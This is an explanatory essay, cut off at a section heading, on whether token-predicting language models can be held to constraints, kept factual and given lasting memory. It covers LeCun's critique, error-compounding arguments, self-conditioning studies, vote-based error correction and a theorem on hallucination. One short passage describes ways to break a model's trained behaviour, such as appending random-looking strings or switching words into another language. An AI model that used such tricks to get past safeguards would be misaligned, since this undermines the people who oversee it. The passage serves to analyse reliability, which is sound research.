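# Whether language models that predict tokens can be held to constraints and given lasting memory

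## How these models write, and the claim that they cannot be controlled

A large language model is a neural network, a program with a very large set of adjustable numbers, that learns from an enormous body of text to predict how a text will continue. Nearly all the well-known ones, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are autoregressive, which means they write one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. People use them to answer questions and write software, and increasingly to take actions such as sending email or buying things. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can reliably hold such a model to a rule, and whether it can have a memory that outlasts a single conversation.

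The most prominent doubter is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on neural networks. He was chief AI scientist at Meta from 2018 to 2025. NYU's *CILVR Seminar* (2026) lists him as a professor at the university and executive chairman of AMI Labs, which he founded to build a different sort of system. LeCun thinks the way autoregressive models write gives them a flaw that only a major redesign could remove.

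### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a fixed list. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Yann LeCun gave much the same account in a 2024 podcast interview, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*. He added that the method suits language because the list of possible tokens is finite, so a computer can assign each one a probability.

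Write the tokens of a text as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its steps, where the bar means "given":

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any distribution over texts. Even a machine that wrote only true sentences would have a distribution that factors this way, so we can't rule anything out from the formula alone. The accuracy of the network's estimate of each factor matters, and so does what happens after it samples a bad token.

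Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.80 and "Sydney" 0.15 (the figures are invented). If it then gives a full stop a probability of 0.90 after "Canberra", the ending "Canberra." has a probability of 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. The random draw produces "Sydney" about one time in seven. The result is a hallucination, a plausible but false statement. In the basic procedure the model cannot delete the word, so it has to continue from it. It may write a correction, or it may go on as if Sydney were the capital. Software can also take the most probable token every time instead of drawing at random. This makes the output repeatable, but if the model rates "Sydney" highest, it will write "Sydney" every time.

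The probabilities come from the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), the slides for a talk at MIT, puts the usual count at between one billion and 500 billion. Pretraining, the first stage of training, largely determines the weights. The network predicts the next token of a real text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Since the probabilities add up to one, the combined probability of the other tokens falls by the same amount. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, the full text of the same conversation, LeCun remarks on how indirect this training is. It scores each next token and never a passage as a whole, and he finds it "not obvious why this actually works at all". The procedure also does not favour a true sentence over a false one that people often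 write.

Post-training then turns a predictor of text into something that answers questions and follows instructions. LeCun usually calls it fine-tuning. In one version, experts write example answers and training adjusts the weights to make the model's answers more like them. In another, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate many of the model's outputs and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more probable. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation between LeCun and a senior Google executive, describes both methods. LeCun adds there that a machine can check outputs that are programs or mathematical proofs.

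After that, the weights normally stay fixed, and neither a user's question nor the model's reply changes them. The context window does change from one use to the next. It is the text the model can take into account at one time, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the model's own output up to the current token. An instruction is therefore more text for the model to condition on, and no separate mechanism makes the model obey it. On its own, the model keeps nothing from a conversation after it ends.

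### What LeCun claims, and since when

LeCun was making his case by the spring of 2023. On 24 March, at NYU's public debate *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), he predicted that nobody in their right mind would be using autoregressive models five years later. A listener's notes from May, *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023), include his claim that such models cannot be made factual or non-toxic.

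The MIT talk followed on 21 July 2023. On one slide, LeCun wrote that autoregressive models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc.", that they "are not controllable", and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The slide also included a formula in which the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially as the answer gets longer.

In *Objective-Driven AI*, a talk at Harvard on 28 March 2024, LeCun (2024) kept that slide, added "no memory" to the list of what language models lack, and called for systems with persistent memory and for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". His slides for a New York University seminar on 10 September 2025, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025), repeated all three points, listing the lack of factuality and control, the need for persistent memory, and safety by design. They also added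 the condition "assuming independence of errors" to the formula, which he had told Fridman the year before was "a very strong assumption".

The first part is a flat statement of impossibility, but the slides present memory and safety by design as things that future systems need, so the reader has to infer that present ones fall short. LeCun has made this explicit elsewhere. He told Fridman that language models "don't really have persistent memory", and in a Paris talk of February 2025, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he said that language models now rely on fine-tuning for safety.

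LeCun has a second argument against control, quoted less often than the formula, that does not need errors to be independent. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that many of the questions people ask are similar, so developers can collect good answers to perhaps 80% of them and train the model on those. The rest form a long tail. Any training run covers only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and a person who looks outside that fraction can find one that breaks the model. He gave two examples of changes that can disrupt a model's trained behaviour: adding a random-looking string of characters to the prompt, and replacing a few words of an English question with their equivalents in another language. The 80% is illustrative, not measured. Still, this seems to me the better of the two arguments, because it accepts that training works on the prompts it covers and attributes the failure to the rest.

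On memory LeCun has less to say.

In *World Models*, the slides for a lecture at Brown University on 1 April 2026, LeCun (2026) lists memory as one of four abilities that any intelligent system needs, along with understanding the physical world, reasoning and planning. He divides memory into factual, working, episodic and procedural, which roughly cover facts, the task at hand, past events and how to do things. He also calls for "large-scale associative memories", stores that return an item when given something related to it.

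"By design" means that the way a system produces its output should itself exclude unsafe results. Fine-tuning only changes how likely such results are. In LeCun's alternative, fixed cost terms that the system must respect while it plans are meant to exclude them.

LeCun's emphasis shifted in 2026. The Brown slides leave out the error formula but still list persistent memory and "controllable and safe" among the aims, as does the home page of his company, AMI Labs, *Real World. Real Intelligence*. In the lecture he spoke more about the physical world and, Brown University (2026) reported, about the danger of agents that cannot predict the effects of their actions. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reports that he repeated the point about physical laws and consequences in Seoul in October.

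On the same visit, LeCun also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean news report on his opposition to calls for slowing AI development, includes the remark. He thinks current systems are not clever enough to escape human control. Taken literally, the fine-tuning remark contradicts the claim that these models are "not controllable". The two are consistent only if control means a guarantee and the Seoul remark means that dangerous answers can become rare.

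### Distinctions the claim passes over

A hard constraint is a rule that the output cannot break, because something outside the model enforces it. A soft constraint makes compliance more likely without guaranteeing it. If software removes every token containing a digit before each token is selected, the output will contain no digits, whatever the prompt. If a user asks for no digits, or trainers reward answers without them, digits become rare but not impossible, because the last step of a standard language model gives every token a probability above zero. Training can lower that probability but cannot make it zero.

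So LeCun is right that fine-tuning alone gives no guarantee. But hard constraints, which are enforced from outside the model, work only for rules that a program can check. The filter on digits would let "twelve" through, and no program can recognise every false or cruel sentence.

Following an instruction is also different from telling the truth, though LeCun's slide lists "factual" and "controllable" side by side. The *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* includes his complaint that users can persuade a language model that 2+2=5. A model that agrees is doing what its user wants but is wrong, so in this case refusing to agree makes it more accurate and less obedient. Telling a model to state only facts also does not give it any facts.

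LeCun himself distinguishes a bare language model from the system around it. In the conversation with Manyika, he says a "pure LLM" does no search, but some systems have a language model generate many candidate answers and a second network pick the best, and those are "no longer pure LLMs". He considers this a very primitive kind of search. A product may also include a filter, a search engine, a verifier (a program or second model that can reject an output) and a person who approves each purchase. So even if a language model cannot be controlled on its own, a product built around it might be, though the product still passes on any errors its checks miss.

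The phrase "no memory" also needs care. The weights hold a great deal of information from training, and the context window holds the current conversation, so a model can refer back to something the user wrote an hour ago. But the bare model cannot carry anything new into the next conversation. Persistent memory is information that a system keeps from one session to the next and can use and revise later. Revising it matters as much as storing it, because a system that has stored a user's address in Leeds must stop using it when the user moves to Cardiff.

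### What would count as success

Much of the disagreement over control comes from people holding the same model to different standards. Some want a guarantee that a failure cannot happen. Others want a low failure rate, which can differ greatly between ordinary use and deliberate attack. A third group accepts failures as long as something detects and corrects them before they do harm.

| | Guarantee | Low failure rate | Failure noticed and corrected |
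|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | No false statement can appear | False statements are rare on the questions people ask | The model abstains (declines to answer), or a verifier rejects the statement |
| Controllable | No prompt can make the system break the rule | Breaches are rare, even when people try to cause them | A monitor blocks the output or stops the action |
| Persistent memory | The system recalls every stored item exactly, and a deleted item has no further effect | The right facts usually come back in later sessions | Someone can find a wrong or outdated item and change it |

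The demand for safety "by design, not by fine-tuning" has no row of its own in the table because it is a choice of which column to judge by. Under this demand, no failure rate is low enough if training alone produces it. LeCun does not always hold to that standard. His claim that the models "cannot be made factual" is about guarantees, but his long-tail argument is about how often and where failures occur. In Seoul he compared developing AI under proper safety standards to building jet aircraft, which regulators certify without requiring proof that they cannot crash. His opponents tend to answer the claim about guarantees with evidence about how often and where failures occur. A falling error rate does not refute the claim that errors remain possible, though that possibility alone does not show that a system is unfit for use.

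Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, answers LeCun's formula by arguing that one token's error is not independent of the next and that a model may correct itself. Defenders of post-training answer his long-tail objection by saying that models apply what they learn to prompts they have never seen. Engineers can point to software that imposes a hard constraint on an unchanged model by removing forbidden tokens before each draw. The reply on factuality is that a model can learn to abstain and that a verifier can catch much of what it still gets wrong. The reply on memory is that a system can save notes in an outside store and retrieve them later, or write new information into the model's weights. The reply to his demand for safety by design is that a fixed penalty on unsafe outcomes protects people only from the outcomes the system predicts.

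## Whether errors must accumulate as the output grows

LeCun's formula takes one line to derive. Let e be the probability that a token is wrong, meaning that it takes the answer outside the set of acceptable answers. Each token is then right with probability 1 − e. If errors are independent, these probabilities multiply, and the probability that all n tokens are right is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

When e is 1%, a 100-token answer is entirely correct about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about four times in 100,000. The half-life, the length at which an answer has a 50% chance of being entirely correct, is ln 2 / −ln(1 − e), or about 69 tokens here.

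The same formula also has an optimistic reading. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve it for H, the number of steps a model completes with probability s when it gets each step right with probability p, which gives H = ln(s) / ln(p). Raising p from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain on a test of single steps, but it raises the half-life (H at s = 50%) from 69 steps to 693. The probability of success still approaches zero as steps are added, but how fast depends on the error rate e, which can fall a long way.

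Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but disputes the premises. The formula holds only if the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. One bad token must also spoil the whole output, as it would in a password but not in most essays.

LeCun's argument can be made without assuming that errors are independent. If hᵢ is the probability that token i is wrong given that every earlier token was right, then by the chain rule the probability of no error in n tokens is exactly (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ), however the errors depend on one another. If no hᵢ is smaller than some fixed positive number ε, this product is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which declines exponentially as n grows. Anyone who wants to avoid LeCun's conclusion therefore has to show that the error rate falls towards zero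 as the output grows, that models can repair their errors, or that the errors don't matter.

### Whether the error rate is constant

Suppose a model gets 1% of its tokens wrong on average, but all the mistakes fall in one tenth of its answers, where the rate is 10%. At 100 tokens, about 90% of its answers contain no error, whereas the formula gives 37%. Sawtell-Rickson's objection that errors are not independent is therefore a good one, and the effect can be large. But in the tenth of answers where the mistakes cluster, almost every answer of that length contains one.

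Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose that the clustering happens within each text. They divide tokens into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and n − k others that grammar and context largely settle:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

They suppose that e_non goes to zero as context builds up, so reliability depends almost entirely on k. If k grows like the logarithm of n, the probability of a correct text falls only as a power of n. If k grows like the square root of n, the probability falls faster than a power of n but more slowly than an exponential. If k stops growing, because a long argument rests on a fixed number of decisions, reliability stops falling too.

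This is a hypothesis that Arbuzov and colleagues did not fit to data. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. The hypothesis holds only if the share of key tokens shrinks as texts get longer, but they describe that share as small and stable. If key tokens are 9% of every text, k grows in proportion to n and the decline is still exponential, with a longer half-life.

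There is also reason to expect the error rate to rise. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a forum post that argues against LeCun, gives the best informal case for his view. The model learned from text that people wrote, but in use it continues text that it partly wrote itself, and each sampled token can move that text a little further from the training data. For example, a model writing chess commentary may say that a player has captured the queen when nobody has. Chess books don't contain that sort of mistake, so the model continues as if the capture had happened, and its later moves get worse.

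Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, used a result from imitation learning to set limits on the total error. If the average error per token on human text is ε, the total over T tokens lies between Tε, if errors do not cause further errors, and T²ε, if they compound as much as possible. They then tested the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with no post-training, on texts of up to 512 tokens, and the total error grew almost with the square of the length. They measured error as distance from a reference model's predictions, so the total does not count false statements.

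The evidence is harder to interpret for agents, which are models that take actions in a loop. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) used data from METR, an organisation that rates tasks by how long they take a person. He found that assuming a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve. Under that assumption, an agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord took the fit as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

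If an agent's failure rate is constant throughout a task, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports a fraction between a sixth and a quarter. Ord has since changed his mind, and concluded in 2026 that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

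Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such data cannot establish whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. Suppose an agent always succeeds at half of all tasks, and on the other half has a constant failure rate that halves its chance of success with each additional hour. Its overall success rate is 75% on one-hour tasks, 62.5% on two-hour tasks and about 56% on three-hour tasks. The curve flattens as if the agent became more reliable while it worked, although its failure rate never changes within a task. Zhao proves that a rising failure rate within each task can produce the same curve.

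To get around this, Zhao had two open reasoning models work through the same problem at two lengths and compared accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect, and with the lists held fixed, asking for more steps did not consistently lower accuracy. So an error rate measured on short tasks may be too low for the opening steps of a long one.

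The newest models also do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests how well models build working 3D scenes in code. At 13 steps, GPT-6 Astra scored roughly a fifth of what it scored on short tasks, and so did Claude Fable 5.1 running inside Anthropic's coding tool. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran inside OpenAI's coding tool. Its weights were the same in both cases, so the software around a model can change how quickly its performance declines.

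### Models that repeat their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues ran the most direct test of how models perform over a long run. They gave each model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one or more words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any error is a failure to carry out simple instructions repeatedly.

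The first experiment tested seven open models, from 4 billion to 32 billion weights, which answered directly with one word per turn. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

A constant error rate could produce that decline. But Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting it as right if the model updated its previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong. This accuracy also fell, so the models were getting worse at the individual steps.

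Accuracy could have fallen because the text grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what fraction would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, accuracy was still below its starting level, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors. A model makes more mistakes when its own earlier mistakes are in its context window, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A likely explanation is that training rewards the most probable continuation, which after a column of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

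Larger models stayed accurate for more turns. Models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse when it contained errors.

Thinking, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, removed self-conditioning on this task. Qwen3 models with thinking turned on were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right rather than to continue the pattern, or that it may help that the software drops the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons anew at each turn.

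Thinking also let models complete more steps in a single turn. The researchers measured how many words a model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six. Among the thinking models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude-4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the error rate were constant, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini about one in 540. All of these are 2025 models with newer successors.

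Simpler remedies worked less well. Telling models to recheck their previous total each turn helped the Gemma models at first, but then they ran out of context window. The Qwen thinking models gained almost nothing from it and sometimes got the recheck wrong. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped a lot, but this works only when the last total contains everything the model needs.

Adding up words is a toy task, and Sinha and colleagues describe their results as observations about current models that further training might change. They also read failed agent runs, already annotated by other researchers, from three more realistic benchmarks. Judging by hand, they found that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, looked like self-conditioning, and they note that this judgement is subjective.

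### Recovery, and two ways of being right

Self-conditioning makes the formula too optimistic. Recovery pulls the other way, and a small model shows how strong its effect can be. Miranda proposes describing a system as always in one of two states, on track or off track. Suppose that at each token a system on track goes wrong with probability 0.01, and a system off track recovers with probability 0.2. If qₙ is the probability of being on track after n tokens, then

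qₙ₊₁ = 0.99 qₙ + 0.2 (1 − qₙ)

The probability q of being on track stops changing when 0.01 q = 0.2 (1 − q), which gives q = 0.2 / 0.21, or about 95%. Each token multiplies the distance from that value by 0.79, so the system has practically settled after 20 tokens. It is on track about 95% of the time at both token 100 and token 100,000.

The probability that the model has never gone wrong still falls as 0.99ⁿ, to 37% at 100 tokens and almost zero at 1,000. Both results come from the same system. The 95% matters to someone who wants only the final answer to a calculation, because a slip that the model corrects on the way doesn't affect that answer. For someone who publishes every word, or lets the system send payments as it goes, the relevant figure is the 37%.

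The result depends on the recovery rate. If it were 0.001 instead of 0.2, the same system would be on track only 9% of the time in the long run. Miranda proposes testing the two-state model against the exponential formula, using systems with a verifier, but reports no results.

Models sometimes recover from errors. In the discussion under the forum post, one commenter considered LeCun refuted because a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer and then revise it, so the probability of error goes up and then down. A defender of LeCun's view replied that a long text by a model still becomes exponentially less typical of human writing. The post's author answered that atypical text need not be wrong, which seems right. The commenter's example shows that the no-recovery premise is false in general, but not how often models recover.

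Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, comes close to measuring one for a single small model. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a ledger one record at a time and wrote a running count on each line. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one earlier count in the model's history to a number ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false number and was still wrong 16 to 20 steps later. When a line supplied from outside the model stated the correct count before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps.

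*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, concludes that models correcting themselves without outside feedback do not reliably become more accurate and sometimes become less accurate. A system usually has to find an error before it can repair it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether six leading models could find the step at which a long run had gone wrong. Two of the largest open models identified the exact step in fewer than 20% of software tasks. The longest runs were the hardest. Telling whether a run had failed at all was far easier, which at least lets a system start again.

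An undetected error spreads to later steps. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests models on data analysis over many turns. Failures specific to long interactions made up 52% of GPT-5.4's errors, the lowest share of any model tested. The most common of these failures was doing the current step correctly but starting from a wrong earlier result.

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, use 196 tool calls to compute MD5, a standard function that turns a message into a fixed-length code. The model had to copy four large numbers from each stage to the next, and one wrong digit would make the final code wrong. The code was correct in 21 of the 34 runs that produced one. Another 71 runs produced no code, some because the researchers stopped them during development.

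Pai and Xian point out that 99% accuracy per step would give success only 14% of the time, and conclude that the limit on length is not fundamental. Their results are still consistent with the formula, because (1 − e)ⁿ gives a success rate of 21 in 34 when the model makes one error in about 400 steps. If all 105 runs count, the rate is one error in about 120 steps. Success also depended heavily on the setup. It collapsed when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from the context window, because the model needed that reasoning to keep track of its place. Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, suspected that removing old reasoning protects a model from its past mistakes.

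### A million steps without an error

If models rarely find their own mistakes, a system can try to stop each mistake before the next step builds on it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a system, MAKER, that did this with the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually managed five or six disks, or up to 63 moves, and failed beyond that. MAKER solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

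MAKER uses a separate call to the model for each move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The prompt omits the rest of the history, so the model has no long record of mistakes to imitate. The system samples several answers for each move and accepts one once it is k votes ahead of every other answer. It discards any response that is too long or badly formatted, because the researchers had found that such responses were more often wrong.

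The reliability of the vote follows from a short argument. Suppose each sample is right with probability p, and all the wrong samples agree on a single wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. It contains some number w of wrong votes and w + k right ones, so its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Now swap every vote. The result is a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The first is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as probable as the second, whatever w is. So a right verdict is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as a wrong one, and

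P(right verdict) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For a task of s steps, raise this to the power s.

If p is 0.99, a wrong verdict is 1/99ᵏ times as likely as a right one. With k = 3 that is about one in 970,000, so a run of 1,048,575 steps should contain about one error and has a 34% chance of containing none. With k = 4 the chance of a perfect run is about 99%. Each extra vote of margin makes an error at any step about 99 times less likely, so the margin needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The actual run used gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model, without thinking and with k = 3. A margin of three was enough because the model's error rate on responses of normal length was about one in 1,000.

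The exponential formula still applies to MAKER. Without improving the model, the researchers made e so small that it did not matter over a million steps.

This was possible because the researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into tiny steps, each with a single right answer that the program could match exactly. The model also had to give the right answer more often than any wrong one at every step. If the model favours a particular wrong answer, voting selects that answer, and more votes make that outcome more certain.

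Meyerson and colleagues checked for such shared errors before their full run. In two separate runs over 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step was wrong in both. Even so, one step in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting before an answer got far enough ahead. Shared errors may be more common on other tasks. Seven of Pai and Xian's longer runs skipped exactly the same eight rounds of the calculation. Voting helped little on the adding task used by Sinha and colleagues, perhaps because the samples made the same mistakes, though the researchers did not test for that.

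Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi without a language model. They chose the puzzle to test execution. They leave for later work the question of how to divide an open-ended job, such as drafting a contract, into steps small enough to vote on.

### The recent case for a limit

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, July 2026) is the strongest recent defence of an exponential limit, and it drops most of what critics disliked in LeCun's version. Its theorem does not need independent errors or a constant error rate. It counts an output as acceptable as long as its distance from a correct output stays within a set tolerance, so an unexpected word is not always a failure. A paraphrase can have a distance of zero.

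Suppose that at every step an output that is still acceptable has at least a probability ε of leaving the tolerance on the next token, even if it has made no errors so far. Then the probability that an output of L tokens is acceptable is at most

γ × e^(−εL)

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718… and γ is a number no greater than one that gets smaller as minor deviations build up. With ε at 1% and L at 100, and ignoring γ, the limit is 37%, the same as LeCun's.

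The proof assumes that making two texts longer never brings them closer together, a property Majumdar calls monotonicity. This means that later tokens never undo an error. The assumption is reasonable if the output is a permanent record in which every false sentence counts. It fails if only the final answer counts, because a model can write that 17 × 24 is 398, check its work and finish with 408. It can also fail for programs, which Majumdar uses as an example, because a later line can redefine a faulty function so that tests that would have failed now pass. The theorem therefore greatly strengthens the claim that longer outputs are more likely to contain an error somewhere, but not the claim that they are more likely to be wrong at the end.

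The other key question is how large ε is. The theorem assumes that ε has a lower limit but does not give its value. If ε were one in a million, the bound would hardly matter for a text of 10,000 tokens.

Majumdar also considers a perfect checker that finds and replaces deviations as they happen. The checker makes γ shrink more slowly, which slows the decline. Majumdar expects such checks to work well for code, where most tokens depend mainly on others nearby, and badly for poetry, where a word's fit may depend on lines not yet written. The supporting measurements cover only 32 tokens at a time, so they are weak evidence for a claim about whole poems.

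Real checkers also let some errors through. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that checks each step, tries again after a rejection and keeps the first attempt that passes. Let α be the fraction of accepted steps that are wrong. Allowing more attempts makes the system less likely to run out of tries but does not reduce α. If every step has this error rate and the system never repairs an error it has accepted, the chance that all N steps are right is at most (1 − α)ᴺ. This bound has the same form as LeCun's formula, with α in place of the model's own error rate.

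A 95% chance of completing 100 steps without an error requires α to be below about one in 2,000, and for 10,000 steps it must be below about one in 200,000. A formal proof checker can meet that standard, but few other checkers come close. Liu and colleagues add that this requirement is for the worst case, and that a system that can go back and repair accepted steps can succeed with a less accurate checker.

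## Requiring a model to state only what is true

Even a short answer can be false. In May 2025, four researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts, and none was in the right season. Checking intermediate steps could not have produced the right date, because the model did not have the information.

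*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a theorem about why models make up facts. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

### Falsehoods from error-free text

Training text contains mistakes, and models repeat some of them. The theorem covers a case that ought to be easier, in which every training text is true. It connects writing true statements to judging whether a given statement is true. A model that seldom writes falsehoods must give true statements higher probabilities than false ones, so anyone could use those probabilities to sort true statements from false ones. If the training text gives no basis for sorting them, the model will write falsehoods.

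To make this exact, let V be the set of plausible texts that are valid and E the set of plausible texts that contain an error. Build a test in which half the items are true texts from the same source as the training data and half are random members of E. Then turn the language model into a classifier by labelling a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E. The theorem is

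P(model writes an error) ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between the share of real text that lies above the cut-off and the share of the model's own output that does.

The proof has two cases, one for each kind of misclassification. A false text above the cut-off makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate. True texts make up half the test, so the share of real text below the cut-off is twice the misclassification rate that those texts cause. The model puts the same share of its own output below the cut-off, to within δ. Valid texts there have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the model's output below the cut-off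 must therefore be errors.

Suppose a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training data. One date is right and 364 are wrong, and a model with no information gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date and gets half the test wrong. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

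The bound is only useful if δ is small, which is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they gave a 70% chance of rain. The theorem requires only that the share of real text above one probability cut-off match the share of the model's output above it, and pretraining tends to make them match. Suppose 70% of real text but only 60% of the model's output lies above the cut-off. Multiplying the probabilities above it by slightly more than one, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to one, would make the real text more probable, which is the aim of pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the training loss under this change, so δ should be close to zero once training has settled. They also reprint OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated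 after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

For arbitrary facts, which no pattern predicts, the theorem gives a minimum error rate. It uses Alan Turing's result that the share of items appearing exactly once in a random sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays people later ask about will be ones the model never saw, and a calibrated model will get nearly all of these wrong. The full result subtracts corrections of about two percentage points with 100 million training examples, so the minimum error rate is about 18%. With one million examples, the corrections are much larger and the minimum drops to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method does hardly worse than 20%, so with enough data the bound is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated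 model can achieve.

Country capitals appear many times in the training data, so the bound does not apply to them, and models rarely get them wrong. Titles of books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, yet models are notorious for inventing references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, suggests that the network stores titles less well than a database would. Better models can reduce such errors. In ten trials reported in the 2025 version, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, spelled the word out and found one. But written reasoning cannot supply a birthday that was missing from the training data.

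### Which systems the theorem covers

The proof treats a language model as one probability distribution over whole texts. It does not involve tokens or the order of writing, so it does not depend on the way models write, which LeCun blames for their unreliability. A system that composed a paragraph all at once would face the same bound if its developers fitted it to the same text, so changing only the order of writing would not remove this source of falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues remark that, statistically, writing one word at a time is no more significant in a model than in a human speaker. The theorem would not cover a system that did not fit a distribution to text, but such a system would still have no information about a birthday missing from its training data.

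The theorem does not make falsehoods inevitable. A program that answers only from an accurate database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, never states a falsehood. The bound does not prevent this because the program is badly calibrated. In the birthday example, a model that always abstained would always give a reply that the real texts never contain, so δ would be one and the bound would fall below zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, therefore says that hallucinations are not inevitable, but that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

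LeCun's claim that these models "cannot be made factual" is therefore too general. It is right about a pretrained model that matches the statistics of its training text, at least for facts the model had no way to learn. Post-training can move a model away from those statistics and train it to abstain. Whether that works depends on how reliably the model identifies answers that are likely to be false, and on how many correct answers it withholds along with them.

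### Why models go on guessing after post-training

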